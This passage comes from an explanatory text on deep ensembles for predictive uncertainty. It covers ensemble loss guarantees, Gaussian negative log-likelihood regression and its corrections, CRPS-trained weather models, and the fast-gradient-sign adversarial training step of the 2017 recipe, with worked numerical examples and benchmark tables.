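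That explanation may be incomplete. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler baselines.

An ensemble whose networks all train on the same data doesn't capture how much the networks would change with a different training set. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, estimated the size of this effect. For CIFAR-10, they made 25 versions of the training set by randomly weighting the examples without dropping any, and trained 25 networks on each version. They then split the disagreement among the networks into a part due to the data and a part due to random starts and shuffling. The first part was 11% as large as the second on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet and 37% on a set of news articles.

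On a set of 900 skin-lesion images the figure was 66%, so an ordinary deep ensemble would miss roughly two fifths of the total epistemic uncertainty. The small dataset may not be the whole reason, because Jain and Bates trained only a small network on top of fixed, pretrained features here. Still, with a few hundred examples, it isn't safe to assume that random starts capture nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty.

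### Why the average cannot score worse than the average member

One of the 2017 reviewers complained that the method came without mathematical guarantees. It does have one simple guarantee. Because log loss is convex, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' losses. Suppose three members give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their log losses are 0.105, 0.511 and 1.204, which average 0.607. The averaged probability is 0.6, which has a log loss of 0.511.

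The curve of $-\log p$ is convex, meaning that it bends upward, so a straight line between any two of its points lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of points:

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(-\log p_m\right),$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct label. The inequality holds for every input separately and therefore for any test set, familiar or not. The comparison is with the average member, and the best one can still beat the ensemble, as the member with 0.9 does here. But nobody knows before seeing the answer which member will be best on a given input.

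Each additional member also helps on average, as Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* The average over $K$ members equals the average of the $K$ smaller ensembles that each leave out one member, so by Jensen's inequality the full ensemble scores at least as well as the smaller ones do on average. Because the members of a deep ensemble are interchangeable before training, its expected loss can only fall or stay the same as it grows.

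The argument requires a convex loss. Log loss and the Brier score are convex, but the spherical score is not, even though it is strictly proper, so being proper is not enough. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy either. For example, if there are two labels and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two of the members are right, but the average is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong.

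Mattei and Garreau saw the difference when they used MC dropout to distinguish melanomas from benign growths in skin images. As they averaged more runs, log loss fell steadily while accuracy showed no clear trend. Accuracy improved on the images that an infinitely large ensemble would get right and worsened on those it would get wrong.

For the Brier score, the gain is exactly the variance among the members. Write $p_{m,k}$ for the probability that member $m$ gives to label $k$, $\bar{p}_k$ for the average over members, and $Y_k$ for the outcome coded as 0 or 1. Then

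$$\sum_k (\bar{p}_k - Y_k)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k (p_{m,k} - Y_k)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k (p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2.$$

The proof is to write $p_{m,k} - Y_k$ as $(p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k) + (\bar{p}_k - Y_k)$ and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their average sum to zero.

In the example, the members' squared errors on the correct label are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22. The ensemble's squared error is 0.16, which is lower by 0.06, the variance of the members' probabilities (0.9, 0.6 and 0.3). If there are only two labels, counting the other label as well doubles all the errors and the variance. When all members give the same probabilities, the variance is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error, whether the members are accurate or not.

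The variance term does not contain the outcome, so one can compute it without labels. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called it the ambiguity of an ensemble. They measured it on unlabeled data for networks that predict numbers, and used it to help estimate the ensemble's error on new data.

### Averaging probabilities or raw scores

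An ensemble could instead average the members' raw scores and then apply the softmax once. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the raw score minus a constant that is the same for every label. Averaging raw scores is therefore equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the members' probabilities, as *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) points out, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

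The geometric mean gives more influence to extreme members. Suppose there are two labels, and two members give the first label probabilities of 0.999 and 0.3. Averaging the probabilities yields 0.65, while averaging the raw scores yields 0.95.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that many losses have a matching way of combining predictions. When predictions are combined this way, the ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus a measure of their disagreement. The matching method is the ordinary mean for squared error, as in the identity above, and the rescaled geometric mean for log loss. The table applies both means to the members with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, assuming there are only two labels.

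| Correct label | Mean log loss of members | Averaged probabilities | Averaged raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one given 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.607 | 0.511 | 0.443 |
| The other one | 1.192 | 0.916 | 1.028 |

Averaging raw scores gains 0.164 whichever label is correct. Averaging probabilities gains less (0.096) when the label the ensemble favours is correct and more (0.276) when that label is wrong, which is a reason to average probabilities if the main aim is to avoid confident mistakes.

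Averaging raw scores can be more accurate than averaging probabilities when the members are of different kinds. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks trained on sound with networks trained on video to recognise emotions in short clips. At every ensemble size from two to eight, averaging raw scores was the most accurate method and averaging probabilities was the least accurate. Calibrating the networks first closed part of the gap, which suggests that mismatched confidence was one cause. The members of a deep ensemble share a design and training procedure, so their confidence should be much better matched.

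### The first results

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of $M$ networks with $M$ runs of MC dropout on two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN (house numbers). They used a plain network with three hidden layers of 200 units each for MNIST, and a convolutional network, a design specialised for images, for SVHN. The ensembles had lower classification error, log loss and Brier score on both datasets. Two other network designs gave similar results on MNIST. The dropout rate for MNIST was set to 0.1 after 0.5 had done worse, so the comparison did not use an obviously bad setting for dropout.

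The ImageNet experiments used Inception networks and tested only the effect of ensemble size, because of the computation required. Top-5 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct label is not among the five most probable labels. The Brier score here is the sum over all 1,000 labels.

| Networks | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 6.1% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
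| 2 | 20.5% | 5.3% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.6% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

The guarantee from Jensen's inequality applies to the last two columns but not to the fall in error. The table is evidence that ensembles work at this scale, but without a dropout column it can't show that they beat the alternatives there.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues next tested the networks on unfamiliar inputs, giving those trained on MNIST digits the letters of NotMNIST. As $M$ grew, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions on letters rose much faster than that of MC dropout, whose predictions for some letters remained almost certain. On real digits both methods had low entropy, as they should. The members' predictions agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and differed more on letters that looked unlike any digit. Results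 were similar for networks trained on SVHN and tested on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the predictions of an ensemble trained only on dogs became less certain for other objects as networks were added.

The last test was closer to practical use, where someone might accept every prediction above a chosen confidence threshold and pass the rest to a person or another model. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with NotMNIST letters and measured the accuracy of the accepted predictions at increasing thresholds. Letters always count as errors, so the accuracy is high only if the network's confidence on them is low. For example, if 9,000 digits and 3,000 letters pass a threshold of 0.9, the accuracy is 75% even if the network classifies every digit correctly.

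With MC dropout, accuracy stayed low even at high thresholds, because many letters still passed them. The ensembles did much better. Accuracy depends on the proportion of letters in the mixture, so the curves are useful for comparing methods but do not predict a deployed system's accuracy.

### How many networks are worth paying for?

The ImageNet scores improved quickly at first and then slowly. Going from one network to five cut the top-1 error by 3.1 percentage points, but another five cut it by only 0.4. For the Brier score, theory predicts this pattern. Let $V$ be the variance of one network's probabilities across training runs, summed over the labels. Averaging $M$ independent runs reduces that variance to $V/M$, so

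$$\text{expected Brier score} = B_\infty + \frac{V}{M},$$

where $B_\infty$ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble. Two networks achieve half of the possible improvement, five achieve 80% and ten achieve 90%. Fitting $B_\infty$ and $V$ to the first and last rows of the ImageNet table gives predictions of 0.294 for two networks and 0.280 for five, which match the measured values. The fitted $B_\infty$ is about 0.270, so no number of additional networks of this kind would improve the score of ten by more than about 0.005.

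Mattei and Garreau prove a related bound for all strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The guaranteed gain from the $K$-th member is proportional to $1/(K(K-1))$, so the guaranteed gain from the fifth member is a tenth of that from the second.

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs $M$ times the storage of a single network and $M$ times the computation, both for training and for each prediction. Running the networks in parallel saves time but not computation. MC dropout also needs $M$ runs per prediction, but it trains and stores only one network. One of the 2017 reviewers therefore called it unfair to compare $M$ networks with $M$ dropout runs, but added that, judging by the figures, the ensembles still did better with fewer networks than dropout had runs.

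Gillis and Trappenberg say that ensembles of five networks are still common. They also warn that the fivefold increase in computation can be prohibitive for large models, which take a lot of computation to train even once.

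## How does a network learn error bars for a numerical prediction?

A dataset of house prices lists what each house sold for, but not how far the price could plausibly have been from that figure, so a network must infer error bars from the size of its own errors. If its predictions are usually off by $100,000 for lakeside villas and by $10,000 for terraced houses, it can learn to output a larger variance for villas.

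In 1994 Nix and Weigend proposed a way to train a network that outputs the mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$ of a bell curve, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used it to train the members of their ensembles. A variance must be positive, so the second output passes through the softplus function, $\log(1 + e^z)$, and a small constant such as $10^{-6}$ is added to keep the variance away from zero.

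### The Gaussian loss

The bell curve gives an outcome $y$ the density

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and taking minus its logarithm gives the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL):

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The first term of the loss penalizes wide error bars. The second penalizes errors, but less when the predicted variance is large. Suppose a prediction is off by 2. Leaving out the constant, the loss is 2.00 with a variance of 1, 1.19 with a variance of 4 and 1.51 with a variance of 16. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, here 4. Over many similar inputs, the variance that minimizes the loss is the average squared error, which is what the variance should be. The loss can be negative, because a density, unlike a probability,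 can exceed 1.

Training on squared error is the special case in which the variance is fixed at the same value for every input, so the first term is constant and the network learns only the mean. People often worked around this by training several networks on squared error and using the spread of their predictions as the error bar. But that spread measures only how much the networks disagree. If all five networks in an ensemble found the true curve, their spread would be zero, however noisy the data.

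Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared learned variances with the spread of an ensemble's predictions on a toy problem with 20 points from the curve $y = x^3$, plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single network trained on the Gaussian NLL gave better error bars than the spread of five networks trained on squared error. An ensemble of five networks trained on the NLL did better than the single network, especially far from the training points. On a real dataset, Year Prediction MSD, the 80% intervals from five squared-error networks contained only 20% of the outcomes, while learned variances were well calibrated.

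### Combining the bell curves

An ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' bell curves. This mixture has the mean and variance

$$\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2.$$

Suppose three ensemble members predict means of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5. The combined mean is 2. The combined variance is 1.17, which is the sum of the predicted noise variance (0.5) and the variance of the three means (0.67). The first term estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. Classifiers need a different formula.

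A mixture can have several peaks, which makes its quantiles awkward to compute, so Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replaced it with a single bell curve of the same mean and variance. An ensemble's log loss is guaranteed not to exceed its members' average when the mixture is used, but not when this bell curve is used. For example, if two members' means both equal the outcome and their variances are 1 and 100, their average loss is 1.15 and the mixture's is 0.60, but the bell curve has a variance of 50.5 and a loss of 1.96. These figures omit the constant term that all the losses share.

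### The regression benchmark of 2017

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of five small networks on ten public datasets. Each network had one hidden layer, and most datasets were split into training and test data in 20 different ways. The table compares the ensembles with published results for MC dropout. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures only the accuracy of the predicted mean. The last column gives the RMSE of five networks trained on squared error.

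| Dataset | NLL, dropout | NLL, ensemble | RMSE, dropout | RMSE, ensemble | RMSE, squared-error ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.46 | 2.41 | 2.97 | 3.28 | 3.09 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.06 | 5.23 | 6.03 | 5.73 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.66 | 2.09 | 1.61 |
| Kin8nm | −0.95 | −1.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.80 | −5.63 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.79 | 4.02 | 4.11 | 4.08 |
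| Protein | 2.89 | 2.83 | 4.36 | 4.71 | 4.49 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.58 | 2.78 |
| Year Prediction MSD | 3.59 | 3.35 | 8.85 | 8.89 | 8.92 |

The ensembles had better NLL than MC dropout on eight of the ten datasets, although the differences on Boston housing and Power plant were tiny. But their RMSE was higher than MC dropout's on eight datasets. Probabilistic backpropagation, a Bayesian method, had the worst NLL of the three on all ten.

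Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attributed the larger errors to training on NLL instead of squared error. The last column supports this for Energy, where the same kind of network trained on squared error had an RMSE of 1.61 instead of 2.09. Yacht is a clear exception. Averaging barely reduced the error on Energy, where a single NLL-trained network had an RMSE of 2.11.

### Why the loss neglects hard points

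In theory, training on NLL shouldn't make the mean any worse, because the true mean minimizes the expected loss whatever the variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the route that training takes. The slope of the loss with respect to the mean is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{NLL}}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2},$$

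so a large predicted variance shrinks the correction to the mean. This is useful if the point really is noisy. However, early in training a network also makes large errors on points that it simply hasn't learned yet. It can lower the loss quickly by raising the variance there, after which those points have little influence on the mean. Meanwhile, the variance falls on the points it already fits well, and their influence grows.

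Seitzer and colleagues trained networks on a sine curve with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error reached the best fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the network still fitted part of the curve badly after 10 million updates and predicted wide error bars there. The points in that part ended up with about a hundredth of the weight they would have had under equal weighting.

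A network trained with negative log-likelihood (NLL) can neglect the data points that matter most. In a simulation of a sliding object, such a network ignored the cases with non-trivial physical interactions, a fraction of the data, by predicting high uncertainty for them, which suppressed updates to the predicted mean. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression for imbalanced data, where some target values are rare.

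### Restoring the weight of hard points

Seitzer and colleagues multiply each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = \lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \rfloor \left( \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right).$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The slope with respect to the mean becomes $(\mu - y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary NLL, and $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same slope as squared error. The table shows the size of the slope for an easy point with an error of 0.1 and a hard point with an error of 2, when the predicted variance matches the squared error.

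| Loss | Easy point | Hard point |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian NLL ($\beta = 0$) | 10 | 0.5 |
| $\beta$-NLL with $\beta = 0.5$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\beta$-NLL with $\beta = 1$ | 0.1 | 2 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, which Seitzer and colleagues recommend as a starting point, single networks had an RMSE of 1.12 on Energy, compared with 2.25 when training with plain NLL and 0.92 with squared error. Their NLL also improved, from 3.22 to 2.41. On Yacht, however, RMSE rose from 1.22 to 2.35, though results there varied a lot between splits. Methods based on Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, generally had better likelihoods than $\beta$-NLL but often less accurate means.

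Another correction guarantees that learning the variance does not affect the mean. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, train the mean on squared error and block the variance output from changing the layers that it shares with the mean. The mean then receives the same updates as it would in a network without a variance output. On the Yacht data, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, this reduced RMSE from 0.657 with plain NLL to 0.023. The mean can therefore never be more accurate than with squared-error training, whereas $\beta$-NLL sometimes produces a more accurate one.

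Some researchers rewrite the loss instead, so that the network outputs two values, the mean divided by the variance and the negative inverse of the variance. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a study of networks for particle physics, found that this stabilizes training but can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise.

### When the variance shrinks to zero

The fault may be less common than these results suggest. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, compared plain NLL, $\beta$-NLL and the other corrections on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data, and generally did not observe the fault. The average error in predicting a person's age from a photograph, for example, was 4.86 years with plain NLL and 4.88 with a constant variance. They trained until the predicted mean stopped improving on held-out data, and suspect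 that earlier studies often stopped when the held-out NLL was lowest, before the mean had converged.

*A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) investigated an irregular decline in variance on Kin8nm. Training for 2,000 epochs or choosing the best of ten runs only partly fixed it, while $\beta$-NLL largely made the decline regular. Learning the variance can also improve the predicted mean, as *Halo* (2026) found for its point forecasts.

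Jordahn and colleagues found that large networks can seriously underestimate the variance on new data. A large network can fit every training point almost exactly, including the noise. Once its errors are close to zero, shrinking the variance keeps lowering the loss, so the network predicts almost no uncertainty on new data. The variances often still ranked the predictions correctly from most to least certain, and multiplying them all by one number, fitted on held-out data, corrected their scale.

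None of the corrections to the slope addresses this, because they all learn the variance from errors on the training data. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested two of them on networks that infer unknown parameters from data. The networks remained overconfident with either correction, and $\beta$-NLL closed less than a tenth of the log-likelihood gap to a method that learns the variance from errors on examples not used to fit the mean.

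Jordahn and colleagues also fit the variance on separate data. They train an ordinary network to predict the mean, freeze it, and then use held-out examples to fit linear variance predictors to its intermediate layers. For one molecular energy, this gave an NLL of −3.46, compared with −2.93 for plain NLL after rescaling. On another molecular target, 200 held-out examples were enough to beat the networks trained the usual way. The method also works on large pretrained models that are too expensive to retrain. Nix and Weigend included a phase of this kind for shallow networks in 1994.

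### A score measured in the units of the outcome

The Gaussian NLL is also sensitive to outliers, because its error term is squared. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a strictly proper alternative. Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[z \ge y]\right)^2 dz,$$

where the indicator is 1 if $z \ge y$ and 0 otherwise. For each threshold $z$, the integrand is the squared error of the forecast for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the temperature will be at most 20 degrees. CRPS adds up these errors over all thresholds.

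The forecast doesn't need to be a bell curve. If it consists of $N$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the score is the mean distance to the outcome minus half the mean distance between samples:

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|.$$

Suppose a model forecasts 18, 20 and 25 degrees and the outcome is 21. The distances to the outcome are 3, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2.67. The mean distance between samples, counting each sample's zero distance to itself, is 3.11. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) subtracts half of this second mean from the first, giving 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11 degrees. Without the subtraction, a model would score best by putting every sample at the median of the outcome distribution. With a single sample, CRPS equals the absolute error.

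CRPS tolerates outliers because it grows in proportion to the distance between the outcome and the predicted mean. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, increasing that distance from 5 to 10 raises the NLL from 13.4 to 50.9 but CRPS only from 4.4 to 9.4. The slope of CRPS with respect to the mean never exceeds 1, so one mistyped value can't dominate an update. The slope depends only on the error divided by the standard deviation, so the easy and hard points in the table above would have equal influence, as with $\beta = 0.5$.

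The drawback is that CRPS penalizes false certainty less than NLL does. If the forecast is off by 1, reducing its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises NLL from 1.4 to 48.6 but CRPS only from 0.60 to 0.94.

### Weather models trained on CRPS

Weather forecasters use "ensemble" for a set of possible forecasts, which a single model can produce. The first neural weather models minimized squared error, which rewards blurry forecasts. A storm forecast in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where it was predicted and one where it occurred, so a blurred storm scores better. Training on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead rewards a set of sharp forecasts with a realistic spread.

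*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model, built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It is a single network with 229 million parameters. Its layers receive random noise, drawn separately for each point of its internal grid, so each run gives a different forecast for the next six hours. The network then uses that forecast as input for the next step. During training, two or four runs start from the same weather, and CRPS compares their forecasts with the actual weather that followed.

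With so few samples, the ordinary formula favors too little spread, because it includes each sample's distance to itself, which is always zero. The "fair" version corrects this by dividing the second sum by $2N(N-1)$ instead of $2N^2$. But with two samples, the fair score is zero whenever one of them equals the outcome, no matter how far away the other is. Lang and colleagues therefore combined 95% fair CRPS with 5% ordinary CRPS.

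They compared 50 forecasts from the model with 50 from the centre's physics-based system, over February to September 2024. The neural model's scores were 5–20% better for most upper-air variables, although its grid was coarser (about 30 km against 9 km). It did worse at very high altitudes, which had little weight in the loss, and its forecasts were too spread out for some variables. It produces a 15-day forecast in about four minutes on one graphics processor.

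Google DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN), described by Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, adds a deep ensemble. To represent epistemic uncertainty, they trained four networks from different random starts, each with about 180 million parameters. To represent aleatoric uncertainty, they give each network 32 random numbers at every step, which affect all its layers in the same way across the globe. They trained the networks using the fair CRPS with two samples.

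In tests on 2023 weather, each of FGN's four networks supplied 14 of the 56 forecasts. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, DeepMind's previous model, on 99.9% of combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time, by 6.5% on average. It predicted tropical cyclone tracks three to five days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did a day closer to the event. It also produced each forecast in an eighth of the time.

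The loss is calculated separately at each location, so it doesn't directly reward forecasts that are consistent across a region. A model could score well at every location and still predict an impossible pattern of rain and sunshine. Yet FGN also predicted regional averages and maximums better than GenCast did. Alet and colleagues suggest that this is because FGN uses only 32 random numbers to vary 87 million outputs, so the easiest way to get the spread right everywhere is to learn how the weather in different places varies together. Some forecasts contained faint honeycomb patterns, which may mean that this constraint is slightly too tight.

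A smaller version of the model, with a single network trained only on one-step forecasts, also beat GenCast on almost every measure, so the four-network ensemble was not essential to that result. Training several networks also carried a risk, because one network's random starting weights led to unstable forecasts. The team noticed this on validation data and fixed it by retraining that network from different starting weights.

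## What does adversarial training add?

Besides the proper loss and the ensemble, the 2017 recipe had an optional third part, adversarial training, which adds slightly altered copies of the inputs to the training data. The idea came from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network's prediction wrong. Christian Szegedy and his colleagues had earlier found such examples for image classifiers, with changes too small for people to notice.

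In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described a way to make adversarial examples that takes little compute. One of their networks misclassified about 1% of ordinary MNIST digits. On digits altered this way, which people could still read easily, it was wrong 89.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial examples can therefore undermine a network's uncertainty estimates as well as its accuracy.

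### The fast gradient sign method

Ordinary training computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weights to lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method computes the slope with respect to each feature of the input and moves the input to raise the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, \ell(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the correct answer. The method keeps only the sign of each slope, so every feature with a nonzero slope moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$.

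Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has two features and the raw score $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2$. For the input (1, 0.5) the score is 0.5, which gives "yes" a probability of 62%. If "yes" is correct, the log loss is 0.47 and its slopes with respect to the two features are −0.76 and 1.13. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the method lowers the first feature and raises the second, which gives (0.9, 0.6). The score drops to 0 and the probability to 50%. The loss rises to 0.69, the highest value that changes of at most 0.1 per feature can produce.

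The score fell by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' sizes, $0.1 \times (2 + 3)$. With $n$ features and an average weight size of $m$, the fall is $\epsilon m n$, so thousands of invisible changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this effect is the main cause of adversarial examples, because the usual building blocks of neural networks behave almost linearly. A linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by this method. For a deep network, the method is only approximate, since the slopes change as the input changes.

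### The smoothing argument

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the method during training. At each step, they altered the input, kept its label and minimized the sum of the losses on the original and the altered copy. They set $\epsilon$ to 1% of each feature's range, which is 2.55 for pixels from 0 to 255. Goodfellow and colleagues had used one value for all features, which doesn't suit data with features in different units. If the houses in a dataset have floor areas from 50 to 450 square metres and between 1 and 9 rooms, the 1% rule changes the area by 4 square metres and the number of rooms by 0.08.

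Each altered copy needs its own pass through the network, so the step roughly doubles the computation for training. Predictions take no extra computation.

Adversarial training was meant to smooth the predictive distribution. Ordinary training rewards a high probability for the correct answer at each training input, but a flexible network can still change its prediction abruptly a short distance away. Ideally, the network would train on every combination of small upward and downward shifts in the input features, but $D$ features have $2^D$ combinations, or about $10^{236}$ for an MNIST image.

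Random combinations take little compute, but most do little to make the example harder. In the two-feature example, the four possible moves change the score by −0.5, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.5, so half of them make the example easier. Random moves become less effective as the number of features grows, because the effects of the individual changes largely cancel out. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image had weights of the same size, the adversarial move would change the score by 784 units and a random one typically by about 28. The adversarial copy is close to the worst case within the allowed distance, so a network that predicts well there probably also predicts well between the original and the copy.

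Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that training with noise was ineffective against attacks. A network trained on digits with random $\pm\epsilon$ noise misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 17.9% for one trained on adversarial copies. Adversarial training also lowered the error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one comparison. However, when the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

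### What the 2017 experiments found

On MNIST, adversarial training improved accuracy, log loss and the Brier score at every ensemble size. It also worked better than training on randomly perturbed inputs, and two other network designs gave similar results. When networks trained on MNIST digits were tested on NotMNIST letters, the entropy of their predictions rose slightly faster with ensemble size if training had included adversarial examples.

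The gain was much smaller on SVHN, the house-number dataset. Adversarial training helped a single network slightly, but the benefit faded as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested that adversarial training may not move the boundaries between classes much when the classes are already well separated, and said this needed more investigation. They did not try adversarial training on ImageNet because of the computation required.

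Adversarial training did not help significantly with numerical predictions. A single network's negative log-likelihood (NLL) went from 2.55 to 2.57 on Boston housing and from 1.61 to 1.51 on Energy, changes well within the variation between data splits. On Naval propulsion it worsened from −5.65 to −4.08, so the predicted density at the true outcome fell by a factor of almost five.

A likely reason is that adversarial training gives each altered input the same answer as the original. A slightly altered picture of a 7 is still a 7, but a house with 4 more square metres should cost a little more. When the outcome depends precisely on the inputs, this teaches the network wrong answers and widens its error bars.

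### The reviewers' doubts

One conference reviewer of the paper by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called adversarial training its weakest part, and kept that view after raising the paper's overall score. The reviewer found the link between smoothness and calibration vague, and asked why adversarial training helped with images but not with numerical predictions. They also wanted a comparison with simple data augmentation, such as randomly cropped images, to show whether adversarial copies were needed.

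The objection about smoothness is a good one, because a network can be perfectly smooth and still badly overconfident. This would be true of a network that output 0.99 for "dog" on all the blurred photographs, which show a dog 70% of the time and a wolf otherwise, and on every slightly altered copy. Smoothness can help where a network has memorized individual examples, since it discourages abrupt changes between similar photographs with different labels. But with changes of only 1%, the neighbourhoods of two photographs will rarely overlap.

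In the published paper, the comparison with random changes to the input shows that the direction of the change matters, at least on MNIST. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described crops and flips as complementary to adversarial training, but did not test them against it. They argue that local smoothness protects against unfamiliar inputs and a badly specified model, but concede that adversarial training "is not strictly necessary in all cases".

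### How the step dropped out

In 2019, Fort and colleagues, including Lakshminarayanan, noted that adversarial training had helped in some of the 2017 experiments, but wrote "we will ignore adversarial training". Gillis and Trappenberg now leave it out when they describe how to build a deep ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), which studies how to tune weight decay, temperature scaling and early stopping, also leaves it out.

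*CLEAR* (2025), which proposes a way to recalibrate error bars, notes that the 2017 paper reads as if adversarial training were one of its main contributions, but that many people who now use deep ensembles consider it optional. It adds that the original regression results give little reason to include adversarial training.

### Easily fooled inputs are poorly calibrated

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much an adversarial attack had to alter each test image to change the network's label. They sorted the images into ten equal-sized groups by this measure. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack and almost perfectly calibrated on the hardest. ImageNet showed the same general trend, although the very easiest group was fairly well calibrated.

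Independently trained networks also differed most in their predictions for images on which they were easily fooled. An ensemble is therefore already less confident on many of these images. This may be why the benefit of adversarial training on SVHN faded as the ensemble grew, though nobody tested that explanation in 2017.

Qin and colleagues used the finding without training on adversarial copies. Their method builds on label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct label from 1 to, for example, 0.95 and spreads the rest over all the labels. They lowered the target separately for each of the ten groups. After every pass through the data, they compared confidence with accuracy on held-out images about as easy to fool as those in each group, and lowered the group's target further if confidence was too high. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy,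 in percentage points, for the same network design.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 2.37 | 7.95 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing by ease of fooling | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| Mixup | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 |

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training is the only method here that trains on adversarial copies, and it lowers the target confidence for them. It barely helped on CIFAR-10 and made calibration worse on CIFAR-100. Mixup, a simple form of augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels, did far better. The reviewer had asked for a similar comparison, but this version of adversarial training is designed to resist attacks and differs from the 2017 adversarial training step.

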